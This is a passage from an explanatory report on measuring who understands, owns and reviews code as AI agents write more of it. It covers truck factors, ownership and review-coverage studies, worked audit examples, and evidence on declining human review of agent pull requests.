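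The Avaya project lost an average of 209 files a quarter in this way. The researchers estimated that losses in the worst 5% of quarters would average 797 files, or 3.8 times as many. They had only eight quarters of Avaya data, so that estimate depends on the curve they fitted to it. But Nassif and Robillard's *Revisiting Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss in Software Projects* found a similar pattern in eight open-source projects, where losses in the worst quarters were 1.9 to 11.4 times the average. An organization that plans for average turnover may therefore be unprepared for the departures that cause the largest losses.

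Simple truck factors exaggerate the danger in one respect. When Rigby and colleagues simulated random departures, the projects lost more files than they did when people actually left. Nassif and Robillard suggest that the people most invested in a project may be less likely to leave it.

Other developers also took over some of the abandoned code. Wilson (2021), reviewing *Quantifying and mitigating turnover-induced knowledge loss*, quotes its finding that 81% of the developers who took over files at Avaya, and 54% at Chrome, had at least a year's experience on the project. Their general knowledge of the system presumably helped them understand files they hadn't written. But in seven of the eight projects that Nassif and Robillard studied, at least a quarter of the abandoned files stayed abandoned for two years or more.

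It is less clear how much harm lost knowledge does. The dissertation *The impact of knowledge loss on software projects* reports the unexpected result that Chrome had fewer defects after release when more developers left and when more joined. A count of abandoned files shows where knowledge may be missing, but it doesn't predict failures by itself.

An organization that reliably records who wrote each line can extend this approach to AI by treating each agent as a developer who leaves as soon as the change is merged. A file in which agents wrote at least 90% of the lines then counts as abandoned from its first day, unless a person has learned it.

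Without good attribution, abandoned files can drop out of the count when agents edit them. Suppose people who have left wrote 190 of a file's 200 lines, or 95%. An agent then reformats 20 of those 190 lines under a current developer's name. The departed developers' share falls to 85%, so the file no longer counts as abandoned, although nobody has learned anything about it.

### Simulating the effect of AI-written code

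In *The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models*, Cury and Avelino (2025) simulated how DOE and truck factors would change if developers didn't get credit for code that AI wrote. To choose a realistic amount of AI-written code, they looked for files on GitHub that contained links to ChatGPT conversations, and compared the code in each conversation with the lines added in the same commit. Counting only exact matches, they found that the copying rate varied widely, with an average of 39% and a median of 31%.

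They then applied the 39% rate to 24 popular projects, without data on which code AI had written. In five scenarios, they randomly selected 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% or 50% of the files each developer had worked on and removed 39% of the lines that developer had added to them.

The scores changed little. When half of the files were affected, the average DOE in those files fell from 2.84 to 2.72. But across 24 projects and five scenarios, 86 of the 120 truck factors fell and one rose. The median fall was two developers. The code editor Visual Studio Code went from 18 to 16 in the 50% scenario, while the web framework Ruby on Rails went from 455 to 374. Four projects, all with small truck factors, kept the same value in every scenario.

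In this simulation, Cury and Avelino assumed that developers learn less from copied code and removed credit accordingly. They didn't measure whether anyone understood less. Removing lines can only lower a developer's DOE, so it isn't surprising that truck factors mostly fell. The simulation does show that small changes in the scores can change the truck factor.

The simulation probably also understates how much agents can reduce people's understanding of a region of code. It credited AI with the same 39% share of randomly chosen files, which is closer to pasting from a chat window than to having an agent build a whole module. It did not change developers' credit for creating files, so the developer in the worked example still scores 3.45 even with every line credited to AI. That score is higher than about three-quarters of the original scores in the files affected by the 50% scenario.

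The starting values are another reason for caution. Avelino and colleagues calculated a truck factor of 9 for Rails in 2016 using DOA, while Cury and Avelino calculated 455 using DOE. The project grew in the meantime, but knowledge of it probably didn't spread fifty-fold, so much of the difference presumably comes from the method. A team can compare truck factors from the same method over time, but it shouldn't treat one as a literal count of the people it can safely lose.

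### Wheeler's argument against authorship metrics

Wheeler argues that AI-generated code has made all these metrics invalid, not just less accurate. The argument runs as follows:

1. The truck factor, DOA and the turnover models all depend on one inference: if someone wrote a piece of code, that person probably understands it.
2. That was reasonable while people wrote the code themselves, but someone can merge an agent's code with or without understanding it, and the history looks the same either way.
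3. Any record of authorship is therefore compatible with full understanding, partial understanding or none.
4. So authorship no longer correlates with understanding, and a truck factor calculated from it is meaningless.

Wheeler rejects adjusting the metrics by subtracting agents' lines, giving more weight to carefully reviewed changes, or ignoring changes merged too quickly for anyone to have read them. In Wheeler's view, these adjustments still rely on the authorship record, which no longer contains the information needed to estimate who understands the code. A developer may understand a module without ever having changed it, or may have merged most of it without understanding any of it.

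Wheeler limits the claim, accepting that the metrics still work, imperfectly, on code written by people who understand it. Wheeler proposes measuring understanding directly instead, and predicts that truck factors will fail to show which teams struggle with incidents in AI-heavy systems. Nobody has yet been able to test this prediction.

### Whether authorship still correlates with understanding

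Wheeler's fourth step doesn't follow from the third. Two things can be correlated even if every combination of them is possible. Suppose 100 developers have each merged an agent-written file under their own name, and 40 of them understand it. Of 100 colleagues who have never touched the files, five do. Every combination occurs, but developers with their name on a file are eight times as likely to understand it. There is no correlation only if the proportion who understand is the same in both groups, and someone has to measure both to find out.

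The argument would also imply that DOA was meaningless on human-written code. The surveys show that authorship was compatible with any level of understanding long before AI. Most of the ratings in the 2018 study came from people who had changed a file but didn't know it well, while others knew a file well after a single commit. But Wheeler doesn't believe DOA was meaningless there, and the correlations of around 0.3 suggest it wasn't.

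Some evidence suggests that people who use AI to write code still understand part of it. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) describes an experiment in which 33 developers rated their understanding of generated code only slightly lower than their understanding of code they had written themselves, and about half reported no difference. In interviews afterwards, however, all of them agreed that they generally understand generated code less well, and nine said that it feels more like unfamiliar code. The developers weren't asked to rate code they had never seen, so the experiment doesn't test Wheeler's claim.

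*(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), a user study that tested people with questions about their code and a task extending it, found that coding agents harmed their understanding. *Is This Code Mine?* (2026) reports that students read a median of 30% of the code their agents wrote before committing it, and that 45% of students read 20% or less. Someone who has read 30% of a file probably knows more about it than someone who has read none, but may still be unable to check it.

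So the correlation has probably weakened without disappearing. The best single predictor reached only 0.33 on code from before agents were common, and an even weaker relationship would be a poor basis for deciding that a region is safe. Wheeler could therefore be right that teams shouldn't rely on a healthy truck factor, even if the logic behind that conclusion is wrong.

Wheeler's claim about reweighting is only partly right. If a team has only a list of who committed what, no formula can extract information the list doesn't contain. But several of the adjustments Wheeler rejects add new information. Editor logs can show whether someone opened a file, and review records can show whether anyone asked a question about it.

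In Sankaranarayanan's experiment, the novices who had to explain the generated code were better at fixing it than those who used AI freely. A commit history might look the same for both groups, but a log of who had explained the code would help predict who could fix it.

Subtracting agents' lines can also help if the attribution is good. In the ten-file example, it would leave files 1 to 3 and 8 to 10 without a human author, and the truck factor would correctly fall to 0. If Ana had studied files 1 to 3, the adjusted figures would wrongly suggest that nobody knew them. The team could correct that error by talking to her, which the unadjusted figures would give them no reason to do.

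### What authorship records can still show

Authorship records are still useful for finding code that no human has any recorded contact with. Although a name in a file's history is weak evidence that someone understands the file, the lack of any current employee's name is better evidence that nobody does, because people usually leave some trace when they write, change or discuss code.

To find these regions, a team can remove the work of agents and of people who have left from the complete history, then list every file in which no current employee has written a line or left a review comment. If it has editor logs, it can also consider who has opened each file. In the ten-file example, this search would find all six files that nobody understands.

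The list will include some files that people do understand, since people also learn about code in design meetings or by building things that depend on it. The team should therefore ask around before treating a file as a blind spot. Unlabeled agent work is a more serious problem because it looks like a person's work. In the tax service from the previous section, 60 unlabeled changes appeared under a developer's name, so this search would wrongly skip the files they affected. The list should also include parts of the code with poor attribution.

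It is better to rank files by what would happen if they failed than by the importance score in Knowledge Islands, which adds up the DOE scores of everyone who has worked on a file. Once a team removes agents' contributions, a critical file that agents wrote may have no human contributors left and look unimportant.

For files that have human contributors, the scores can be used to choose whom to ask first. The person with the highest score may not understand the file, but is probably a better first choice than a colleague picked at random. That person's answers, and preferably a direct test of what they know, should count for more than the score.

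## Finding who owns each part of the code

A knowledge model can be used to find whom to ask about a piece of code, but not who is responsible for it when something goes wrong. For that, a team needs to know who owns the code, and people use "owner" in three ways. The measured owner is whoever made most of the changes, according to the version-control history. The declared owner is the person or team the organization has named, usually in an owners file or a service catalog. The felt owner is whoever considers the code theirs.

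An engineer who wrote most of a search service by hand could easily be its owner in every sense. If an agent starts making the changes instead, the agent may become the measured owner while the engineer's name stays in the owners file, and she may no longer think of the code as hers.

### Measured ownership

The standard measures of code ownership come from a 2011 study of Microsoft Windows, *Don't Touch My Code!* by Bird, Nagappan and colleagues. A developer's ownership of a component is their share of all the changes made to it. The component's ownership score is its top contributor's share. Another measure is the number of minor contributors, who each made less than 5% of the changes.

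Suppose a company's search service received 200 changes in six months. An agent made 150 of them (75%) through its own account, Maya made 30 (15%), Omar made 12 (6%), and four other developers made two (1%) each. The agent is the top contributor, and the last four developers are minor contributors.

Leaving out the agent, on the other hand, makes the service appear to have a strong human owner, even though people made only a quarter of the changes. Maya made 30 of the 50 human changes, so her share rises to 60%. If the agent had committed under her name, she would appear to have made 90% of all changes. A team should therefore report both the share of changes that people made and the top person's share of those human changes.

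*Code Ownership* (Thongtanunam and Tantithamthavorn, 2024) lists counting commits and counting lines as the two common ways to measure ownership. The two methods can give very different results when agents write code. If an agent adds a 3,000-line module in one commit and Omar follows with 19 one-line corrections, each in its own commit, Omar owns 95% of the module by commits and less than 1% by lines.

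*Code Ownership and Software Quality* (Greiler, Herzig and Czerwonka, 2015) counts commits on the grounds that an engineer has to know a file to change even a few lines of it. The engineer no longer has to know the file when an agent makes the change.

### Ownership and defects in human-written code

In *Don't Touch My Code!*, Bird and colleagues examined whether Windows binaries (compiled programs and libraries) with a clear owner failed less often. Wilson (2011) reproduces the correlations in a review of the paper. In Windows Vista, the number of minor contributors correlated at 0.86 with failures before release and 0.70 with failures afterwards. For the top contributor's share, both correlations were −0.49, so binaries with a clear main contributor tended to fail less.

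Windows 7 showed a similar pattern before its release, with correlations of 0.93 for minor contributors and −0.29 for the top share. After release, the correlations were only 0.25 and −0.02, but many binaries had no reported failures when the researchers did the analysis.

Size could explain much of the link between minor contributors and failures, because large binaries attract more contributors and also have more failures. In Vista, size alone had a correlation of 0.75 with failures before release. But binaries with more minor contributors still had more failures after the researchers controlled for size and other known factors. The researchers suggest in their introduction, reproduced in Bacchelli's lecture slides *Socio-technical Aspects in Software Systems*, that when many people contribute and nobody is clearly in charge, communication breaks down and the parts stop fitting together.

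Greiler and colleagues repeated the study on Windows, Office, Office 365 and Exchange, using files and folders instead of binaries. Because few people work on any one file, the researchers called a file weakly owned if no one person had made at least half of its changes. Weakly owned files had six times as many bugs on average as files with a strong owner, and all of them were in 10% of the folders.

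However, code with a strong owner could still be buggy. The researchers trained a classifier to find buggy files from ownership measures alone. Typically, about 74% of the files it flagged had at least one bug, but it found only 38% of the buggy files.

Results outside Microsoft were mixed. *An Analysis of the Effect of Code Ownership on Software Quality* (Gall, Devanbu and colleagues, 2010) compared Vista with two open-source projects, Eclipse and Firefox. It found a relationship between ownership and quality in all three, but the strength depended on the project's development process. Greiler and colleagues report that a later open-source study by Foucault and others found a strong correlation in only half of its projects. Foucault's team attributed this partly to "heroes" who did much of the work.

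All these studies date from 2010 to 2015 and concern code that people wrote, so they can't show whether a high top share still goes with fewer defects when an agent made the changes. The result for minor contributors may carry over better, because a developer who has an agent change an unfamiliar service is in much the same position as a minor contributor at Microsoft. Bird and colleagues advised teams to scrutinize minor contributors' changes more closely, and the contributors to talk to someone experienced with the component before changing it. That advice still seems sensible if the company has such a person.

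### Giving credit for review

Authorship measures ignore a senior developer who reads and criticizes most of the changes to a service but writes few of them. Thongtanunam, McIntosh and colleagues (2016), in *Revisiting Code Ownership and its Relationship with Software Quality*, added a measure for such people. They divide each change equally among the people who reviewed it, add up a developer's portions, and divide by the total number of changes:

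review ownership = (sum of 1 ÷ number of reviewers, over the changes the developer reviewed) ÷ (total changes)

In another version, each reviewer's share depends on how many comments they made. Anyone with a share above 5% is a major reviewer. Combining this with the authorship measure distinguishes, for example, a minor author who is a major reviewer from someone who is minor as both author and reviewer.

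The researchers applied the measures to six releases of two open-source systems, Qt and OpenStack. Between 67% and 86% of a module's contributors had only reviewed its changes. Depending on the release, 18% to 50% of these reviewers were on the project's official list of core developers, so measures based on authorship alone missed many core developers. Among minor authors, 13% to 58% were major reviewers.

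Review ownership also helped explain defects. Modules with no defects after release tended to have more minor authors who were major reviewers. Modules were more likely to have defects when a larger share of their contributors were both minor authors and minor reviewers, and this relationship held in five of the six releases after the researchers controlled for size, recent changes and other factors.

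This matters more when agents write the code, because reviewing may be the only contact anyone has with it. Suppose that Ruth wrote no code in the search service but commented on 90 of the agent's 150 changes. She was the only reviewer on 80 and shared the other ten with Maya, and nobody commented on the rest. Ruth's review ownership is (80 + 10 × ½) ÷ 200 = 42.5%, and Maya's is 2.5%. By authorship, Maya ranks first among the humans and Ruth doesn't appear, but Ruth is probably the better person to ask about what the agent has been doing.

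Review ownership can still overstate what someone knows. Under the version that divides changes equally, Ruth would get the same credit for correcting a variable name as for questioning how the service ranks its results. Thongtanunam and colleagues also included only modules where every change was reviewed, and the reviewers read code at the pace people wrote it. At the company that He and colleagues studied, pull requests per reviewer doubled as AI use grew, so the same share of reviews may now reflect less attention to each one.

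### Auditing declared ownership

Many teams use an owners file to record who is supposed to look after each part of the code, since version-control history can't show this. On GitHub, the file is called CODEOWNERS, and GitHub asks the people or teams listed for each part of the repository to review any pull request that changes it. A service catalog lists the team responsible for each running service and how to reach that team. People usually maintain these records by hand, and the records go out of date when staff leave or change teams.

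A company can check them in three steps:

1. Compare the named owners with the staff directory to see who still works there. If the owner is a team, look up its current members, because a team can keep its name after everyone who knew the code has left.
2. Check whether each owner has changed the code or commented on a change to it in the past six months, the period that Thongtanunam and colleagues used. Leave out changes that agents made under the owner's name and approvals without a comment.
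3. Count the agents' changes in each region over the same period and add them up for each owner. An owners file lists regions separately, so it doesn't show how much one person has to answer for.

Suppose the company with the search service has four other services, and its owners file names someone for each. The audit finds the following for the past six months:

| Service | Declared owner | Still employed | Changes the owner wrote | Agent changes the owner commented on | All agent changes |
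|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Maya | Yes | 30 | 10 | 150 |
| Checkout | Maya | Yes | 4 | 26 | 310 |
| Email | Maya | Yes | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Reports | Omar | Yes | 0 | 0 | 45 |
| Refunds | Lena | No | 0 | 0 | 85 |

Only Search and Checkout have a listed owner with any recent recorded contact with the code, although the owners file looks complete. Lena has left, and Maya hasn't touched Email. In Reports, the agent committed its 45 changes under Omar's name, so simply counting changes by name would have made him look like an active owner.

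Maya is responsible for 520 of the 650 agent changes, or 20 a week. Spending 15 minutes on each would take five hours a week on top of her other work. She has commented on 36 of the 520, or about 7%. The company could make Ruth the owner of Search, since she already follows the agent's work there. That would leave Maya with about 14 changes a week.

Email, Reports and Refunds may still have people who know them well. Greiler and colleagues interviewed engineers on Office, which discouraged strong individual ownership. Engineers there worked on many different files, and an expert in the area approved the changes. The engineers worried about files they hadn't realized so many people were changing, but not about files that many people changed by design.

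Greiler and colleagues suspected that nobody was really responsible for the files that surprised the engineers. They recommend assigning an owner where responsibility is unclear, but advise against forcing strong ownership everywhere because it can stop knowledge from spreading. A company should also ask who is responsible for its agents' work, since a service that many people direct agents to change may have a group of informed owners or none.

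### Whether people feel that AI-written code is theirs

An owner can pass all these checks and still not think of the code as theirs. The feeling of ownership was common before AI assistants. Greiler and colleagues cite earlier research at Microsoft that put personal ownership of code at 72% and team ownership at 92%.

Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, measured how AI changes this feeling of ownership. They asked computer science students to complete a function in each of three short C programs. Some students could use ChatGPT, while the others could search the web without generative AI. Afterwards, the students estimated how much of the submitted work was their own rather than from AI or the internet. Among the 55 students analyzed, the average estimate was 44.6% with ChatGPT and 80.8% without it. On a separate 1-to-5 scale of felt ownership,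 the averages were 2.92 with ChatGPT and 4.30 without it.

The students who used ChatGPT also remembered less about the tasks. Because the researchers assigned students to the groups, access to ChatGPT probably caused the difference in how much ownership they felt, at least for beginners doing short exercises.

Students who worked with agents often felt that the design was theirs but the code was not. In *Is This Code Mine?*, only 27% of 33 students agreed that the code was truly theirs, and 42% credited themselves with at most a tenth of it. One wrote, "I was the engineer of the construction, and the AI was the bricklayer". *Beyond the Commit* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) draws on 11 interviews with professionals at the bank BNY Mellon and lists ownership of work as one of six factors to consider when judging how AI assistants affect productivity.

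How strongly people feel that code is theirs may also roughly indicate how well they know it. In *Is This Code Mine?*, students who credited themselves with more of the code reported knowing it better, with a correlation of 0.49. Both measures are self-reported, and someone may feel attached to code they no longer understand. But if a declared owner says a service isn't really theirs, the company should find out why.

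### Whether people can explain code they wrote with AI

*More Code, Less Understanding?*, a 2026 experiment by Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues, uses "code ownership" more narrowly, to mean the ability to answer questions about code one has just produced. This tests understanding and shows how much an owner might know about code listed under their name.

The researchers analyzed results from 69 people: 47 students, eight researchers and 14 professional developers. Each did two programming tasks, one with any AI tools they liked and one without. One task was to write a program or test suite from scratch, and the other was to extend or repair existing code. The researchers varied the order and which task allowed AI, and gave people up to 75 minutes per task.

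After each task, OpenAI's o1 model generated questions about that person's code. Most were about where the code did something or why the person had written it that way. The researchers discarded trivial or meaningless questions and graded the answers by hand. People had up to 20 minutes to answer and could look at their code, but couldn't use AI.

The median participant completed 84% of the task with AI and 35% without it, but the median share of correct answers fell from 100% to 87.5% with AI. After adjusting for experience, task and other differences, the researchers estimated that AI lowered the chance of a correct answer by about 6 percentage points (plausible range 1 to 11).

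AI helped most with writing a set of tests from scratch, but that task also had the biggest loss in correct answers. The median completion rate was 100% with AI and 42.5% without it, while the average share of correct answers was 55% with AI and 93% without. Only about a dozen students did that task, so the exact figures are uncertain.

The result is also uncertain for professionals. When the researchers left out the students, the estimated effect was about the same size but no longer statistically significant. With only 22 people remaining, the data were compatible with either a large loss of understanding or none.

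Even with AI, most people could answer most of the questions, which is some reason to ask a declared owner first. But the programs were small, people had just finished them, and the code was in front of them. Someone who gets a call about a service months after an agent changed it will usually be in a worse position. The researchers caution that the findings may not apply to newer agents, which leave people less to do themselves.

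### What an owner adds to the map

For each region, the map should show the declared owner and when the company last checked that entry. It should also name anyone with a stronger record of writing or reviewing the code than the owner, such as Ruth for Search. This gives the company someone to ask and someone to hold responsible for finding an answer. That person may still be unable to check the work, as with Ginac's payment engineer, who misunderstood code she owned.

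The owner has to be a person, even if an agent does most of the maintenance. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) found that when code merged by an agent needed fixing, the same agent made the fix 69.6% of the time, so agents' code can still be maintained. But when an agent both writes and fixes the code, no colleague has the experience with it to take over, and it is unclear what happens when the model behind the agent is retired.

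The next step is to ask the owners. If Maya says she can't judge the agent's work on Email and doesn't know anyone who can, the company should mark Email as a probable blind spot and keep her name beside it, so that someone is responsible for fixing the problem.

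## Measuring how much AI-written code humans review

If Maya can't judge the agent's work on Email, the company should also find out whether anyone has been reviewing it. Someone may still be able to check work that no one has reviewed, but code that agents have changed for months without human review is a good place to look for blind spots.

### Five measures of review

A team can measure review in at least five ways, each giving stronger evidence than the last that a person examined the code:

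1. Any review is the share of merged changes that received a review of some kind, even from a bot.
2. Human review coverage is the share that at least one person other than the author reviewed.
3. Substantive review is the share with a review that contains a human-written comment. It leaves out silent approvals, in which a person approves a change without commenting.
4. Comments per thousand lines takes size into account. Two comments on a 20-line fix suggest closer reading than two comments on a 2,000-line module.
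5. Reading time relative to size compares how long reviewers spent with how much there was to read.

Most teams can calculate the first four from their code-hosting service's records. Reading time is harder because reviewers don't usually record it. McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014), in *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, used the time before approval instead. They called a review hasty if the approval came sooner than someone reading 200 lines an hour could have finished. A 600-line change needs three hours at that pace, so an approval after 20 minutes counts as hasty. An approval the next morning does not, even if the reviewer only glanced at the code. The measure therefore misses many rushed reviews, but it is seldom wrong about the ones it finds.

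### Removing bots and self-approvals

Bots now do so much code review that anyone measuring human review has to exclude their activity first. At the company that He and colleagues studied, automated accounts produced about 38% of the review records and half of all comments. The researchers identified these accounts by their usernames and email addresses, looked for others that kept posting the same few templates, and settled borderline cases by hand. They also excluded any review whose text matched a tool's template.

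Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, excluded accounts with names ending in "-bot" or "-ci", among others. They wrote the rule so that a person with the login "talbot" would still count as human.

These rules can't catch every AI-written comment that appears under a person's name. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed developers at a large software company for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. Of 996 who described how they used AI for review, 23% had it post unedited comments automatically, and 13% posted unedited AI comments by hand. Some of these comments would pass as human-written.

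Self-approvals are also harder to identify when agents write the code. The usual rule is to ignore reviews by the author of the pull request. But if an agent opens the request through its own account, the agent is listed as the author, and the developer who gave it the task can approve the result and count as an independent reviewer. A team should record who directed the agent and exclude that person's approvals from the count too.

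Suppose the company with the search service does this for Checkout, where the agent made 310 changes in six months. Maya commented on 26 of them, and nobody else commented on any.

| What counts as a review | Changes reviewed | Share of the 310 |
|---|---|---|
| Any review, including by bots | 298 | 96% |
| Any review by a person | 201 | 65% |
| A review by someone other than the person who directed the agent | 155 | 50% |
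| A review with a human-written comment | 26 | 8% |

All four figures are correct, but a manager who saw only the first would think the service was in good hands.

### Whether review coverage predicts defects

Teams tracked review long before agents wrote code, mainly because they expected it to prevent defects. McIntosh and colleagues tested that expectation on four releases of three open-source systems, Qt, VTK and ITK. For each component, they compared review in the six months before a release with the defects developers fixed in the six months after it. They controlled for other likely causes of defects, such as component size and earlier defects.

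In Qt 5.0, the study's model predicted at least one defect in a typical component if people had reviewed fewer than 60% of its changes, and at least two if they had reviewed fewer than 6%. The worst cases included nine components that handle serial ports. Developers had written much of that code in an experimental area with lax review rules, and reviewers had checked at most 10% of the changes to each one.

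But review coverage helped explain defects in only two of the four releases. Many defective components had been fully reviewed. In Qt 5.0, 87% of components with defects had full coverage, compared with 90% of all components.

The researchers then looked only at components with full coverage to see whether review quality mattered. In all three releases with enough data, components tended to have more defects if more of their changes went in without discussion. In Qt 5.0, the model predicted five extra defects where authors alone had approved at least 84% of the changes. *An Empirical Study of the Impact of Modern Code Review Practices* (McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues, 2015) extended the work and found that reviewers' expertise was also linked to software quality.

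These results have not held up well. Krutauz, Dey and colleagues (2020), in *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?*, reanalyzed the original Qt data and applied the same method to the Chrome browser. The apparent effect of review varied between releases and depended on which of several overlapping measures the model included. Models without any review measures fitted the data as well or better. Earlier defects, size and the number of authors predicted post-release defects more reliably.

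Krutauz and colleagues also offer an explanation for the original finding. Changes without discussion tended to be in files that had already had many defects, and such files go on to have more. The lack of discussion may therefore have been a sign of a defect-prone file rather than a cause of the later defects.

So a team shouldn't use review coverage to forecast defects. Looking for blind spots is less demanding, because the team only needs to know where people have recently looked at the code. The studies also covered only human-written code.

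### A company that doubled its output

The most detailed evidence on AI-written code comes from He and colleagues, whose data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests each engineer merged. The company got there ten months later, but human review didn't keep up:

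- The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%.
- The share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.
- The share with a substantive review fell from about 39% to 21%.
- Silent approvals stayed at about 50%.

A dashboard that counted any review would have shown little of this, because the bots took over as people dropped out.

The percentages understate how much unreviewed work built up, because the number of pull requests was growing too. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 by April 2026. If human coverage was still 89% in early 2025, the number that no human reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. The number that people commented on also rose, from 39 to about 65, but that was a much smaller share of the total.

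The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines, while the average developer's monthly output rose from 21 pull requests to 44. If every pull request were of median size, a reviewer reading 200 lines an hour would have needed about four hours to read one developer's monthly output in early 2025 and more than 13 in April 2026. The number of reviewers grew by only half. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without commenting.

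Some of the study's findings are more reassuring. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging an AI-labeled change. When the researchers compared changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, those with an AI label were no less likely to get a human review and drew about 9% more human comments.

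The last result shows that reviewers didn't neglect AI-written changes in favor of other work. AI could still have affected review, because coverage fell for all changes at the same time. When AI helps a company produce three times as many changes, the same reviewers have less time for each one, including those written by hand.

The result on reversals is weaker evidence than it looks, because a team reverses a change only after someone notices a problem, and a fault in a blind spot may go unnoticed for a long time. He and colleagues read these figures as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but acknowledge that the figures don't capture many defects and outages, or code that is becoming harder to maintain.

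Changes started moving faster again in early 2026 because the company let more of its work skip human review, partly by having AI approve some changes automatically. People were not reviewing changes any faster. The slowest tenth of pull requests with a substantive review still took at least 73 hours from first commit to completion, compared with about 63 before the surge. The researchers advise companies to decide in advance which changes can skip human review and to keep track of the code people no longer look at.

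This was one company with unlimited budgets for AI tools and a public target to meet, so other companies may have seen a smaller shift. But it shows how fast review coverage can change, and a map that averages two years of reviews could show a region as well covered long after people stopped reading the code there.

### Agents' pull requests on GitHub

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in public GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars, which users give to projects they like. Of these pull requests, 61% had no recorded review. Of the rest, 59% had reviews only from other agents, 10% only from people, and 31% from both. Overall, only 16% of the agents' pull requests had a recorded review by a person.

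The researchers also compared agents with people in repositories where both had opened pull requests. In those repositories, 71% of agents' pull requests received a review, compared with 65% of people's. Humans took part in reviewing about 30% of the pull requests in each group. If maintainers were ignoring agents' work in particular, the agents' rates should have been lower.

Whether a change gets reviewed seems to depend more on the repository than on who wrote the change. Outside the shared repositories, the full sample contains about 24,000 agent pull requests, and 74% of those had no recorded review. Agents did much of their work in projects with little visible review. The comparison doesn't account for differences in the size or difficulty of the changes.

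People reviewed agents' work differently from their colleagues' work. In the shared repositories, 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix a formatting error, compared with under 2% on human pull requests. Someone who writes such an instruction may have read the code carefully or may just be passing on an error message. A team that relies on substantive review should therefore read a sample of the comments.

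Duma and colleagues count a pull request without comments as unreviewed, so their figures leave out silent approvals. Under that rule, human coverage at the company with the doubling target would have been about 21% in April 2026 instead of 68%. Their sample also includes unmerged changes, which can't create a blind spot.

Amplifying's *Autonomy* (2026) is a public tracker that covers only merged pull requests from agents. In July and August 2026, 45.5% of these pull requests had a human reviewer, counting only repositories that belong to an organization or have at least ten stars. The figure comes from only 268 pull requests, so the true share could plausibly be six percentage points higher or lower, and the tracker is still a preview.

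Amplifying also lists rates for individual agents, ranging from 79.5% for GitHub Copilot to 13.3% for ZCode. Copilot's higher rate doesn't necessarily mean that people are more careful with its work, because Copilot can open pull requests through its own account, and the person who gave it the task may then count as the reviewer. But Devin also has its own account, and its rate is only 32%, so this can't be the whole explanation. Different agents may also be popular in different kinds of projects.

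### How averaging can hide a gap

Bodkin and colleagues measured review in 2,135 open-source AI repositories. They counted merged pull requests from early 2024 and from October 2025 to June 2026. Their main proposal is to have independent auditors test how well people understand AI-produced research.

Throughout the study period, reviewers covered about 80% of the changes without detectable AI use. Coverage of changes with signs of AI use was typically about eight percentage points lower, such as 71% versus 79% in June 2026. But those averages count every pull request equally, so the busiest repositories dominate them. When the researchers instead weighted each repository by its number of regular contributors, both rates were 78%.

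For example, suppose an organization has two repositories, Tools and Platform. Tools has two contributors, who review half of its changes. Platform has 18, who review 90% of its changes. Neither team treats AI-written changes differently from others, but most AI-written changes are in Tools.

| | AI-written changes | Other changes | Share reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools (2 contributors) | 900 | 100 | 50% |
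| Platform (18 contributors) | 100 | 900 | 90% |
| Average over all changes | 54% reviewed | 86% reviewed | |
| Average weighted by contributors | 86% reviewed | 86% reviewed | |

Both averages are valid, but they measure different things. The first shows that people reviewed only 54% of the AI-written work, so it is the one to use for estimating how much went in unreviewed. The second shows that the typical contributor works on a team that reviews AI-written changes as often as other changes. If the organization relied on the second, it could miss the 450 unreviewed AI-written changes in Tools. A map should show each repository's review rate and number of unreviewed changes, and leave averages for the summary.

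Leaving out unusually active accounts can also hide unreviewed changes. Bodkin and colleagues separated out 42 "fleet operators", accounts that had each merged at least 300 pull requests in a quarter. People reviewed 20% of these accounts' changes in June 2026, down from about half in early 2024. The accounts made about 15% of all merged changes that month but nearly 40% of those that no human reviewed. The researchers didn't determine how much AI these accounts used. The decline was smaller among repositories that were active throughout the study, so part of it reflects which projects joined the sample.

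Reviewers also left fewer comments per thousand lines on the changes they reviewed. In early 2024, they left about four. By June 2026, they left 1.8 on changes without detectable AI use and 1.4 on changes with it. Bodkin and colleagues suggest that reviewers are paying less attention.

Most of the fall came from pull requests getting larger, though. Based on the study's totals, the average reviewed pull request without detectable AI use grew from about 370 to 600 lines, while comments on it fell from about 1.4 to 1.1. Reviewed AI pull requests also drew about 1.1 comments each but averaged 770 lines, so their lower comment rate in that month was entirely due to their size.

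Fewer comments per line can mean that people read less carefully, but there are other possible reasons. The study's line counts included generated files and copies of other projects' code, which people rarely read line by line. AI review tools may also deal with small errors before a person looks at the code. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 71% of developers said their own reviewing had shifted toward broader matters such as design and intent, and a good question about design may be more useful than many comments about naming.

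Published figures for human review of AI-written code range from 16% to 71%, largely because researchers count different things:

| Source | Human review | Changes counted | What counts as review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bodkin and colleagues | 71% | Merged changes with signs of AI use, June 2026 | A review by someone other than the author |
| He and colleagues | 68% | All pull requests at one company, about 90% with an AI label, April 2026 | Any human review |
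| Amplifying | 45.5% | Merged agent pull requests, July and August 2026 | A human reviewer |
| Duma and colleagues | 16% | Agent pull requests, merged or not | A human comment |

An organization shouldn't use any of these as a benchmark unless it counts reviews in the same way.

### What developers report

Surveys tend to report more human review than review records show. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 82% of whom said that developers manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells AI code review and so benefits if companies believe that human reviewers can't cope. The 82% figure goes against that interest, which makes it a little more credible, but other results from the survey need more caution.

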